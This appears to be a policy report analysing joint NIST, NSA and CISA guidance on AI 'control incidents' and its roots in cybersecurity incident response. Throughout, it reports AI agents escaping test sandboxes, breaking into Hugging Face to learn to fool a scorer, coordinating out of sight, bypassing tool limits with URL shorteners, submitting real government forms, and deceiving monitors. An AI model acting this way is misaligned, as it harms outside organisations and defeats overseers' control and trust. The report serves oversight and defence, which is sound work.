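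The second part is about deception. An agent may behave differently during evaluation, misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or hide a security flaw it has found. The third is about abilities and behavior that the designers did not foresee. Agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences, and groups of agents may interact in ways that lead to "instability or risky outcomes". Only the fourth part is about malicious people, who may manipulate an agent with planted text or corrupted training data.

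Some of these warnings closely match what happened later. OpenAI's agents, for instance, coordinated on their own message board and attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. The May guidance had warned that agents could game their goals and that groups of them could become hard to control, though it did not predict those events. CISA (2026) also listed "emergent behaviors" among the main risks when it announced the guidance.

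The security agencies had therefore accepted, before the summer's disclosures, that an agent could cause a security problem without an attacker, but they had not fully worked out the implications. In the example that introduces the guidance's behaviour category, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission. Under the definition in Key Practices, this would not be a control incident, because a person with bad intentions gave the instruction. The guidance also uses "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas news reports in October used "rogue" for agents that nobody had directed.

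The guidance is less useful to a developer that tests dangerous abilities. Such a developer cannot limit its agents to low-risk tasks, because it wants to learn whether they can hack. The guidance recommends sandboxes for testing agents before release, and simulated environments in which agents can learn "without causing real security harm". In the summer's breaches, the agents did real harm because such environments failed to contain them.

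The guidance includes ways to limit an agent that misbehaves on its own. Organizations should automatically restrict the agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, keep it from changing the logs, require human approval before it sends traffic out of the network, and test whether it can get past its safeguards. But for incident response, the guidance tells organizations to prepare procedures for "agent compromise", which in cybersecurity normally means that an attacker has taken control. A company that followed this advice in June 2026 could still have had no plan for an agent that broke into another company by itself.

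## Why did the NSA and CISA join NIST as authors?

None of the three agencies appears to have publicly explained why the NSA and CISA signed Key Practices. The most likely reason is that AI agents had begun breaking into other organizations' computers, and such break-ins fall within the two security agencies' field. NIST had also been working on AI incidents since before the summer, under a White House plan from July 2025, which helps explain how the agencies had a detailed document ready by October 2026. There is less evidence that NIST wanted the NSA and CISA for their audiences and staff, or that the White House told them to take part.

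### What the agencies say

NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to giving a reason in the introduction, where they write that control incidents raise new problems mainly because of the "agentic nature and advanced cyber capabilities" of the latest AI systems, meaning that the systems act by themselves and are good at hacking. The NSA and CISA know a great deal about hacking, but much less about why a model would start hacking without being told to. It isn't clear from the introduction which agency contributed what.

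The NSA's press release came four days after the document and is mostly about why other organizations should adopt the practices. The NSA argues that the use of AI is "escalating" and that organizations must be ready for control incidents, "especially during testing". The three kinds of harm it lists are all cybersecurity problems.

Key Practices itself has a wider scope. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA note that a control incident may not involve hacking. An agent could move physical machinery in a way nobody authorized, contact outsiders, or make payments. The NSA's press office left these cases out, which is natural because it was writing for people who defend networks. But the omission also suggests which part of the subject the NSA considers its own.

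The press release singles out network defenders, including those at the Department of War and its contractors, and directs the contractors to the NSA's free security services. This shows whom the NSA hoped to reach, but not whether it proposed the project, accepted an invitation or followed an order. The release doesn't mention the summer's breaches or the White House.

CISA and NIST don't seem to have published their own announcements. This is a little odd for CISA, which emailed its subscribers about the May guidance on agents the same day it released it with the NSA and four allied governments.

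### Who led the work?

Knowing whether NIST or the security agencies led would narrow down the possible reasons. If NIST led, the question is what it wanted from the two agencies. If the agencies led, it is why they took up a problem that usually belongs to NIST's center.

The conflicting press accounts don't establish who led the work. Only the summary above Johnson's article credits CISA and the NSA with leading it. In the article itself, Johnson just calls the document joint guidance from three agencies, and Townsend doesn't name a leader.

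NIST's center may have written most of the document while the NSA handled publication, but this is a guess. The center comes first in the list of authors, and most of the steps cite items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Each page also carries the number PP-26-4396, and the NSA has put numbers of this form on guidance that it led, including the April 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems. However, a publication number only shows whose office processed a document, not who wrote it.

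### AI agents had started to hack

In 2021 In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, analyzed 169 AI incidents that the media had reported since 1988. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) told NIST's May workshop that 95 percent of them involved no attacker. In-Q-Tel's examples of unintentional failures include discrimination, user error and "data drift", which happens when the world changes and a model's training data no longer matches it. A security agency had little reason to deal with most such failures.

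By the summer of 2026, an AI system's unintentional failures could include breaking into a company. The models that escaped their tests guessed passwords, took credentials and exploited software flaws. The NSA and CISA have advised people about these techniques for years.

The developers' failures were also familiar to security specialists. Key Practices recommends technical controls on test environments and monitoring tools that catch a model using access it should not have. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson that the AI companies' test environments had lacked both over the summer. Critics also asked why Anthropic and OpenAI relied on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents instead of hiring established security firms. Guidance signed by the NSA and CISA would carry more weight with these critics than guidance from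 NIST's center alone.

CISA also has experience with AI-driven attacks. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), sent to subscribers on December 1, the agency said it had responded to many US incidents in which human attackers used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. The victims were federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the agents let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but the techniques and the flaws they exploit are the same as before. If this also holds for an agent that nobody directed, the victim would need much the same help. The bulletin is good evidence that CISA had something to contribute, but weaker evidence of why it joined, because it describes attacks directed by people and came out six weeks after Key Practices.

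The first of three problems with this explanation is timing. The NSA and CISA had already warned about misbehaving agents on May 1, before any of the breaches became public, so the breaches can't have started their interest. But the breaches can explain why the agencies changed their audience, from mainly organizations that adopt agents in May to developers that train and test them in October.

Other agencies with a similar claim to authorship were also left out of Key Practices. The FBI, which investigates computer break-ins and co-wrote the April 2024 guidance, did not sign it. Neither did the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which co-wrote the guidance of both April 2024 and May 2026.

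NIST could have asked the NSA and CISA to comment on a draft and thanked them at the end, without making them authors. The document's subject explains why NIST would want their knowledge, but not why they became authors.

### The NSA and CISA reach people whom NIST's center does not

One reason could be that the NSA and CISA reach different audiences from NIST. NIST's center works mostly with AI developers and evaluators. The head of security at a company that makes missile parts may never look at the center's publications, but probably reads the NSA's information sheets. CISA has a similar following among utilities, hospitals and local governments. Any of these organizations could be harmed by an AI agent that someone else runs.

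CISA also had a way to receive information about AI incidents. CISA (2025) published a playbook for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how members can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, how that information is protected, and what CISA will do with it. NIST's staff borrowed the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident for their workshop.

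At the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group founded by large AI developers, advised governments to use "existing institutional strength" for incident response. In slides that NIST published, the forum also warned against assuming that a reporting rule can replace the ability to respond. A government can require companies to report every incident and still lack the staff to respond. The forum didn't name an agency, but CISA has incident responders, while NIST's center does not.

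The weakness of this explanation is that Key Practices is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. There are few of these, and NIST's center already had working relationships with the best known, such as OpenAI, so it did not need the NSA's help to reach them. The NSA and CISA could have reached everyone else by sending out a link to a NIST document. And if NIST had wanted CISA mainly for its audience, CISA would probably have advertised the result.

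CISA's capacity to help is also in doubt. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency ten days after the release as "beleaguered" and still recovering from its staff cuts. In the plan, which runs to 2030, CISA promises deeper partnerships. Writing guidance with NIST and the NSA fits that promise and takes fewer people than sending teams to victims. This could be a reason CISA wanted to join, though it gives NIST little reason to include CISA.

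### NIST was already working on AI incidents

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies to carry out. Its part on incident response says that AI systems could fail and disrupt critical services, and calls for adding AI to the "existing incident response doctrine" of government and industry. The White House chose to extend the system that cybersecurity teams already used rather than ask for a separate one for AI.

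At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the plan's assignment for NIST in *AI Incident Management*. NIST, including its AI center, is to lead work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams take account of AI. The plan's example of equipment is the "fly-away kit", a portable set of tools that responders carry to a victim's site.

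The plan also calls for changes to CISA's playbooks for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities. The playbooks would cover AI systems and tell security chiefs at federal agencies to consult officials who know about AI, including those at NIST's center. The plan gives the departments responsible for the NSA and CISA a leading part in encouraging people to share information about AI vulnerabilities. So more than a year before Key Practices, the White House expected NIST and the security agencies to work on related problems. But it did not ask them to write joint advice for AI developers. The playbooks are for federal agencies that respond to incidents in their own systems.

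NIST started on its assignment before anyone knew about the breaches. On March 31, 2026, it put up a web page for its workshop, where it wrote that AI systems were becoming "both targets and sources of risk" and that this might require new methods. At the workshop on May 14, one session covered attacks on AI systems, another covered misuse and malfunction, and a panel discussed who should do what when an incident involves AI agents. One of the panelists was from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

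Raunak works at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which writes its cybersecurity guides, and Cihon at its AI center. They told the workshop that NIST planned two projects:

- updated advice on responding to cyberattacks against AI systems;
- new recommendations on responding to the misuse and malfunction of AI, especially where it threatens national security or public safety.

Key Practices is closest to the project on misuse and malfunction. Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction include specification gaming, which resembles what OpenAI's agents were attempting at Hugging Face. Other examples on the same slide, such as chatbots that invent facts or encourage a user's delusions, are less closely related.

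The plan and the workshop help explain how the agencies could publish ten practices that refer to NIST's framework throughout, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. NIST had already collected existing guides, tried out definitions, and asked companies where the guidance fell short.

They do less to explain why the NSA and CISA joined. Raunak and Cihon assigned both projects to NIST's own laboratory and center. The published agenda lists speakers from Amazon, Google, the security company CrowdStrike, Japan's AI Safety Institute and several nonprofits, but nobody from the NSA or CISA. Employees of either agency may have been in the audience, since people from government attended. The slides also don't mention escapes from test environments or single out training and evaluation. NIST seems to have narrowed its broad project on malfunction to control incidents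 at AI developers, most likely because of the summer's breaches.

#### The workshop report

NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on November 2, seventeen days after Key Practices. NIST's announcement cites the Action Plan as the motivation.

The report collects participants' views on the responsibilities of the organizations that manage AI incidents, but the participants did not settle how to divide them. NIST lists as future work clarifying how model developers, the organizations that deploy the models and the people who use them should coordinate and share responsibility. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent, built on another company's model, starts canceling operations. The hospital can switch the agent off, but the model's developer may be the only one able to find out why it happened. A plan for such an incident has to specify who investigates, who watches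 for warning signs, and who tells the patients.

NIST's announcement does not include a reason for the joint authorship by NIST, the NSA and CISA, or discuss how the three agencies should divide the government's share of the work.

NIST also intends to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incident response, including SP 800-61, whose current version it finished only in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). It also wants to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, though by November it had already published one, Key Practices. NIST may have drafted its list of future work before October, or it may regard Key Practices as a first step. Either way, the work on Key Practices and the work on the workshop report seem to have partly overlapped, and the announcement doesn't indicate that the NSA or CISA took part in the latter.

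### Did the White House ask for it?

The dates make this tempting, since news of the Super Intelligence Force's first formal meeting appeared the day before Key Practices came out.

On October 14, two days before the release, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing for AI. They wanted federal agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats, including the ability to escape a sandbox (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Key Practices covers part of their request by recommending outside evaluators and stronger sandboxes, but its recommendations are voluntary.

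The document uses "super intelligence" throughout, so the authors must have edited it after the president's order of September 29. But replacing a term takes minutes, and the change doesn't show when they wrote the rest.

Pressure from the task force doesn't easily explain CISA's part, because the White House had left CISA out of the group. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on November 2, after Key Practices appeared, that CISA was still "conspicuously missing". Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure. The White House could easily have added CISA if it had wanted the agency at the center of its response to the breaches.

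The case is a little stronger for the NSA, which is part of the Department of War. The Force had given an under secretary in that department the job of designing a way for AI companies to alert the government, and an instruction to the NSA could have come by this route. But the Force assigned that job only shortly before Key Practices came out, and the NSA's press release doesn't mention the Force.

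In November the Force went on to discuss a different problem, how to get companies in critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Those companies are the possible victims, while Key Practices is mainly for the developers whose agents might cause the harm.

White House pressure could still have affected the publication date. An agency with a nearly finished document has good reason to publish it when the president's staff and two senators are asking what the government is doing. The pressure could also have begun earlier, since the White House was already meeting AI companies in August. Neither possibility explains why the NSA and CISA in particular became authors.

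### What records would show

The four explanations can all be partly true. NIST may have planned the work, changed its focus after the breaches, brought in two agencies that knew about hacking and had useful audiences, and hurried to finish when the White House took an interest. But some of the explanations account for more than others. The spread of hacking by AI agents gives both security agencies a reason to take part. The Action Plan accounts for NIST's role and makes its cooperation with CISA unsurprising, but explains little about the NSA's involvement. The pressure in October came late, from a task force that didn't include CISA.

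Internal records could change this ranking. The agencies probably hold most of what an investigator would need:

| Explanation | Record to look for | What would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had started to hack | The first messages about adding the NSA and CISA as authors | Dates after July 21, and discussion of the break-ins |
| Audience and staff | NIST's invitation, and the agencies' plans for distributing the document | A request for help in reaching defenders or assisting victims |
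| The Action Plan | NIST's schedule of work after the May workshop | The NSA and CISA listed as partners before the breaches became public |
| White House pressure | Instructions from White House staff or the task force | An order to take part, or a deadline for publishing |

Dated drafts would be especially useful. A June draft that already named all three agencies would rule out the breaches as the reason for their partnership. A September draft that named only NIST would make White House pressure much more plausible.

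Congress could ask for these records, and so could a journalist under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST and CISA would be better places to start, because the law lets the NSA withhold much about its activities.

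## Which parts of the document come from cybersecurity incident response?

NIST, NSA and CISA took most of the five-stage plan in Key Practices, and most of the preparatory steps, from the way cybersecurity teams already deal with break-ins. They write that the practices "explicitly draw from and build on" that work. Of the first thirteen steps, numbered 1.1 to 2.3, ten cite an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0) and two cite NIST's incident-response guide as a whole. The remaining step, on telling the agent what its task is, has no reference.

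### The older cycle had four phases

NIST first published its guide to incident response, SP 800-61, in 2004. The 2012 edition, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, stayed current for more than twelve years and divides incident response into four phases.

In the preparation phase, before any theft, the hospital chooses a response team, writes down whom to call, makes backups and secures its computers. Detection and analysis begin when an alert shows the employee's account downloading thousands of records at three in the morning. The staff check whether the alert is real, how far the thief has got, and how urgently they need to act. In the third phase, which combines containment, eradication and recovery, they block the account, remove any programs the thief left behind, and restore the affected systems. In the last phase, post-incident work, they discuss what went wrong and decide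 what to change.

The phases form a cycle. Staff may block one account and find that the thief has a second, which sends them back to analysis, and they use the lessons of the last phase to prepare for the next incident. SANS, a security training organization, divides the same work into six phases, with one each for containment, eradication and recovery, according to slides for a college course at samsclass.info.

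### NIST rebuilt the guide around CSF 2.0 in 2025

CSF 2.0, which NIST published in February 2024, lists 106 results that an organization should achieve, such as containing incidents. Each organization chooses how to achieve them. NIST sorts the results into six functions. Govern covers policy and responsibility, Identify covers knowing the organization's systems and their risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover incidents themselves.

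In April 2025 NIST replaced the 2012 guide with SP 800-61r3, which follows these functions. NIST explained that incidents had once been fairly rare and a team could often resolve one in a day or two, but they had become frequent and recovery could take weeks or months. It therefore wanted the whole organization to treat incident response as part of managing risk. It also left out much of the old technical instruction because the details changed too quickly for a fixed document.

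The new model groups Govern, Identify and Protect under preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover under response. Under the Improvement heading, staff pass on lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for a final meeting.

NIST's staff showed this model at the May 2026 workshop and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient for AI and whether the incidents were "any different". NIST had already begun applying CSF 2.0 to AI in another project, the "Cyber AI Profile". Its preliminary draft, published in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. All three mainly concern attackers, so the profile did not address most of the subject of control incidents.

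### CISA's playbooks turned the cycle into procedures

The two NIST works describe what an organization should achieve and how the parts of incident response fit together. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) give civilian federal agencies a procedure to follow, with a checklist. CISA based the incident playbook on the four phases in the 2012 guide and added coordination during all of them. An agency that finds an intruder has to keep CISA informed while it investigates, because the same intruder may be in other agencies' networks.

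In 2025, the White House wanted CISA to extend these playbooks to AI. That would take more than adding a few examples, because CISA wrote the incident playbook for confirmed malicious activity that is, or could become, a major incident, and it excludes incidents that seem to come only from unintentional behavior. A control incident has no malicious human behind it. An agency whose server an AI agent had entered would probably use the playbook anyway, since at first it could not tell the agent from a human attacker. But the agent's developer might conclude from its own logs that the playbook did not apply.

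NIST, NSA and CISA don't mention the playbooks in their introduction. CISA's influence is easier to see in the document's emphasis on coordination and rehearsal than in any particular step.

The agencies could have started from emergency planning instead. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, took that approach to cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. Emergency planning suits a disaster that disrupts power and hospitals at once, but the events of summer 2026 were break-ins of limited size. Cybersecurity incident response fits them better, and an AI company's security staff already know how to do it.

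### How the stages line up

NIST, NSA and CISA kept most of the old sequence, but they combined some parts and separated others:

| Stage in Key Practices | Phase in the 2012 guide | Function in CSF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | Detection, and some analysis | Detect |
| Respond | Analysis, containment, eradication | Respond |
| Recover | Recovery | Recover |
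| Report | None of its own | Parts of Respond and Recover |
| None of its own | Post-incident work | Improvement, within Identify |

The "Prepare" stage combines three of the six functions. In its opening lines, the agencies describe governing a program, identifying assets and risks, and hardening systems before an incident occurs. NIST grouped the functions the same way in SP 800-61r3. This grouping makes the first stage broad, and the fourteen or more steps under practices 1 and 2 include nearly everything a developer does before an agent starts work.

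"Report" is the clearest departure from cybersecurity incident response. Key Practices has a separate stage for telling others about an incident. CSF 2.0 includes this in responding and recovering, and the 2012 guide had no phase for it.

The document has no stage that corresponds to the old post-incident phase, but it includes that work elsewhere, such as in the instruction to strengthen containment before restarting an agent and in its attention to near-misses. This follows the 2025 guide, in which lessons can come at any time. Removing the phase may still make reviews easier to avoid, because it is easy to check whether a scheduled meeting took place after each incident, whereas an organization that promises continuous improvement can put off the awkward discussion indefinitely.

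### What the codes in brackets mean

Each code has three parts. In PR.AA-05, "PR" is the function Protect, "AA" is its category for identity and access, and "05" is the fifth result in that category. The table lists shortened versions of the results, with the steps that cite them.

| Code | Result in CSF 2.0 | Use in Key Practices |
|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05 | Manage and review access permissions, applying least privilege | 1.1: limit an agent's access to what its task requires |
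| PR.IR-01 | Protect networks and environments from unauthorized access and use | 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5: limit agents' communication and network access |
| RS.MI-01 | Contain incidents | 1.7: prepare ways to block, contain or stop an agent quickly |
| RS.MA-03 | Categorize and prioritize incidents | 2.1: set criteria and severity scores |
| ID.IM-02 | Find improvements through tests and exercises | 1.9 and 2.2: test the controls, and hold drills |

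Least privilege, in the first row, is the rule that a person or program should have only the access needed for the job. A hospital's payroll clerk, for example, can open salary records but not X-rays. Under the same rule, an agent that repairs billing software can access only the copied program. The agencies needed to change very little in this rule because security teams have long applied it to software as well as people.

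PR.IR-01 appears more often than any other code in these steps. Its "IR" stands for infrastructure resilience, not incident response. Step 1.5, one of the steps that cite it, is for developers to keep a strict list of the network addresses an agent may reach. The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October show why such a list is useful. As Hoefer describes the case, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. If the list had contained only the practice copy's address, the model could not have reached the State Department website.

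Two of the codes cited under Prepare, RS.MI-01 and RS.MA-03, belong to Respond, a later function in the framework. They appear under Prepare because a developer needs a way to stop an agent quickly and agreed criteria for ranking incidents before an incident happens.

Robert Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, made a similar argument at NIST's workshop. Saul (2026) advised organizations to list every account and key their AI systems use, trace where the data goes, write down how each system fails, and decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking a working service. Saul attributed good responses to having done this work "when it was boring" rather than to speed.

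A code shows that a step corresponds to something in CSF 2.0, but it is weaker evidence that the step came from there, because the authors could have written the step first and found a code for it afterwards. A likely example is step 1.4, which is meant to have developers restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run the model without supervision. One of its codes, ID.RA-05, covers using information about threats and weaknesses to understand risk, which would fit almost any security measure. Concern about an AI model copying itself comes from AI safety research, and no code in CSF 2.0 describes it.

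### Three steps without a code

Step 1.3 asks developers to give agents instructions that make clear the scope of the task and any "bounds, restrictions, or rules of engagement". It is the only one of the thirteen steps with neither a code nor a reference to the incident-response guide.

The missing code suggests that CSF 2.0 had nothing suitable. Security teams usually control software by limiting what it can do, and they give written instructions to people. Employees sign rules on acceptable computer use, and hired hackers work under "rules of engagement" that list which systems they may attack during a test. The agencies had a precedent in security testing, then, though not in incident response. They may also have forgotten to add a code, so its absence is weak evidence.

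The summer's incidents show both why the step belongs in the document and where it falls short. Accurate instructions might have prevented some of the damage in Anthropic's tests, but they would have done less to restrain Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it had recognized as real.

The other two steps without codes cite SP 800-61r3 as a whole. In step 1.6, developers write a policy on how to respond to particular scenarios and build systems that enforce it automatically. For example, a company might have its systems immediately cut off network access for any agent that reaches an unapproved address. Response teams have long kept similar written plans for common attacks.

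Step 2.3 covers the channel outsiders can use to report an agent's activity. Software companies already run similar channels for people who find security flaws, and CISA has required civilian federal agencies to have them since 2020. With agents, however, the victim may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's channel in July because it did not know whose agents had broken in.

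### The agent as a likely attacker

According to step 1.8, developers should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Network defenders have assumed the same about outsiders for decades, because any computer on the internet receives a steady stream of automated attempts to log in or find a known flaw.

In recent years security agencies have extended the assumption to the inside of the network. Under this approach, called zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even one from a computer in the same building. NIST, the NSA and CISA list zero trust among the established practices behind the Prepare stage, and the NSA's press release links to the agency's own zero-trust guidelines.

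The closest precedent is the insider threat, the risk that an employee or contractor will misuse legitimate access. An agent also has legitimate access, since it starts inside the sandbox with tools and accounts that the operator gave it. CISA published a guide to insider threats in 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, argued that the category should include "machine accounts or AI agents". CISA's guide does not explicitly go that far.

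The comparison doesn't fit the word "frequently", because few employees ever try to break into their employer's systems. A developer can run the same agent thousands of times, and in a hacking exercise it has asked the agent to look for weaknesses. Even if only one run in a thousand finds an open connection, a hundred thousand runs would find it about a hundred times. So an agent in a test environment may find within hours a fault that might go unnoticed for years in an office. These numbers alone make it reasonable to treat the agent as a likely attacker, without assuming that it has bad intentions.

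In step 1.9, developers try to defeat their own controls before relying on them, a practice security teams call red-teaming. The agencies want both people and AI systems to take part. AI systems should do so only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems, since an AI red team could itself cause a control incident.

The last step of the first practice, 1.10, is good engineering in general. Its codes refer to protecting stored data and developing software securely. Gemini guessed passwords and Irregular left a connection open, so this step covers much of what went wrong.

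### Severity, drills and outside auditors

The second practice is about preparing people, and its Step 2.1 recommends that developers decide in advance what counts as a control incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity. The 2012 guide ranked incidents by their effects on services and information and by the effort needed to recover. CISA later used that guide to build a scoring system that combines eight factors into a number from 0 to 100. One factor is what responders know about the attacker. A developer scoring a control incident would have to drop that factor or replace it with something about the agent, which helps explain why the three agencies left a common scale for future work.

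The drills in step 2.2 need less adaptation. CISA already offers free courses to government employees and contractors, schools, and critical infrastructure companies. CISA's *Incident Response Training* describes practice on simulated networks and live demonstrations in which one team attacks a network and another defends it. For AI, In-Q-Tel (2026) runs a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. A developer could combine the two by telling its security staff, without warning, that one of its agents has just logged in to someone else's server.

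Step 2.4 calls for developers to work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that these auditors would assess a company's controls and monitoring during agent tests. Security teams often bring in outsiders for the same purpose. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic would rather see established security firms in this role than research organizations such as METR and Redwood Research.

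Established firms investigate intrusions professionally, can send a team at short notice, and know how to check whether a supposedly closed network is closed. That last skill would have helped everyone who used Irregular's test environment. Large firms with many clients also depend less on the goodwill of any one AI company.

METR and Redwood worked out a motive for the Hugging Face attack from the agents' transcripts. Conventional investigators might have missed it. The motive in their cases is usually money or espionage, so they could trace every server the agents entered without asking why the agents entered it.

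The two kinds of auditor therefore answer different questions, and a developer with the budget for a large model can afford both. Johnson's account doesn't indicate that the agencies prefer either. Irregular specializes in testing AI models and still missed the open connection, so expertise in AI doesn't guarantee sound security.

### Can AI systems be the main monitors?

Under Practice 3, developers should monitor for unexpected activity, which according to Johnson includes models using tools or privileges they should not have. Security teams need to consider the model itself, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the wider network, because each layer can stop an agent or reveal what it is doing. Defenders call this defense in depth. If an agent deceives a monitor that reads its written reasoning, a record of its network traffic may still show the connections it made.

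The amount of data helps explain the heavy reliance on AI monitors that METR's president, Chris Painter, described to Congress. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed about 23,500 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work, to read the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July search. Anthropic found its incidents within about a day, so software must have done most of the searching.

An AI monitor can fail in ways that a person would not. It may have the same blind spots as the model it watches, especially if one company trained both, and a capable agent may learn what the monitor overlooks. The monitor may also refuse to help, as commercial models did when asked to analyze Hugging Face's log of the July attack. People also fail, as OpenAI's staff did when they missed warning signs before the attack.

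Johnson quotes step 1.9, on red-teaming controls before use, as evidence that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI monitors. That step shows that the agencies want people to help test the controls, but it gives little guidance on who should watch an agent at work. The experts Johnson consulted favored a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. AI could sort the records, and people could examine the worrying ones. Simple technical alarms, such as one that sounds whenever an agent contacts a forbidden address, would require no judgment from either.

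Under Practice 4, developers should validate and secure whichever kind of monitor they choose. This is another old concern in cybersecurity, because skilled intruders often turn off logging or delete records before they do anything else. A developer could test a monitor by staging a harmless violation and seeing whether an alert appears.

It is less certain how much of the inherited advice on detection works for AI. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues in its own incident-response framework that guides such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover systems when people can't see the reasons for their decisions or control their abnormal behavior. Staff who can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down much more than they need to. Japan AISI therefore proposes two further criteria for judging AI systems: whether people can see what a system is doing and whether they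 can contain it. NIST also listed monitoring and evidence collection among its subjects for future work in November, alongside its planned update of SP 800-61.

### Evidence, shutdown and restart

The Respond stage begins with practice 5, which is to collect, keep and analyze evidence. Investigators of ordinary break-ins copy logs and computer memory early, because restarting a machine can destroy traces of the attack, and they record who has handled the copies. Preserving records also helps with agents. Without the transcripts from OpenAI's tests, METR and Redwood would have had much less evidence when they challenged OpenAI's explanation of the motive.

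Practice 6 is to mitigate unwanted activity and shut it down. Hale puts the practice of preserving evidence first and "then" the shutdown. A developer that followed this order strictly might let an agent continue attacking a hospital while engineers saved the logs. The agencies advise developers to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, which leaves room to depart from that order. If the tests already record everything an agent does, as practice 3 implies, much of the evidence will exist before anyone needs to stop the agent.

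The agencies also encourage "shut down policies", which Johnson describes as rules for when a company should take a model or a test offline. A written rule helps because stopping a test can be expensive, and the engineers running it may want to wait for more information. The rule also gives a junior employee on a night shift the authority to act.

CISA gives similar advice to the targets of human attackers who use AI, as Eddy (2026) reported in December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Agents work so quickly that a response plan with several rounds of approval can fail, whether or not a criminal is directing them.

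Practice 7 is the only one in the Recover stage, and it uses "recovery" in a narrower sense than usual. In the 2012 guide and CSF 2.0, recovery means getting systems back to normal, such as by restoring clean copies of files. In Key Practices, developers verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work, because the agent may be able to get out again by the same route even after service is restored.

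After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service. That would count as a successful recovery from most outages, but it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had checked containment before resuming testing, its leaders would at least have had another chance to ask how the agents had been communicating.

The agencies advise that executives take part in the decision to restart. This resembles the Govern function of CSF 2.0, which makes leaders responsible for cybersecurity risk. The decision requires weighing the developer's schedule against public safety, and the engineer who repaired the sandbox is poorly placed to do that alone.

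### The labels are inherited too

Key Practices also looks like a cybersecurity notice. The heading "Joint Cybersecurity Information" connects it with earlier advice from the NSA and CISA, and the NSA's press release calls it a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet". TechInformed reports that the NSA used the same label for the May guidance on agents. Network defenders know the format and may read guidance in it that they would ignore in an AI safety paper.

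The sharing mark, TLP:CLEAR, comes from the way response teams exchange warnings. A company under attack may want to share a clue with other defenders without alerting the attacker, so it can mark the message red, which limits it to the named recipients, or choose a less restrictive color. The "clear" mark has little practical effect on a document that anyone can download, but it follows the custom of the agencies' cybersecurity notices.

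The format may also have helped the advice come out sooner and reach more people. NIST usually publishes drafts of its major guides for comment, as it did with the Cyber AI Profile, while security agencies often release information sheets as finished advice. The NIST laboratory that writes the cybersecurity guides is responsible for federal information other than national security information. With the NSA's name and label, the same advice also reaches the people who protect national security information.

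## What changes when the agent itself is the source of the incident?

NIST, NSA and CISA could borrow most of their procedure from work on attackers, but they needed a new definition of an incident. They define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

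### The definition, phrase by phrase

**"Significant"** describes the agent's actions, not their consequences. The agencies add that the actions "may or may not affect an external party", but they don't explain how serious an action has to be to count as significant.

Minor cases will most often test the definition of "incident." In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. In one kind, Claude used URL shorteners, services that replace long web addresses with short ones, to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Claude had evaded a control, but apparently with little effect. One developer might record this as a control incident and another as a software bug. Until the agencies publish a severity scale, each developer will decide for itself what to count,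 and their totals won't be comparable.

"Uninstructed" means directed by neither the operator nor an adversary. The term can be hard to apply because instructions can be general or specific. In the summer's hacking exercises, testers told models to break into a company, and the models broke into a real one, which nobody had told them to do. Those attacks count as instructed only if the testers' orders are read broadly. The narrow reading fits the rest of the definition better, since an agent that strays outside its task is often still doing the kind of thing it was told to do.

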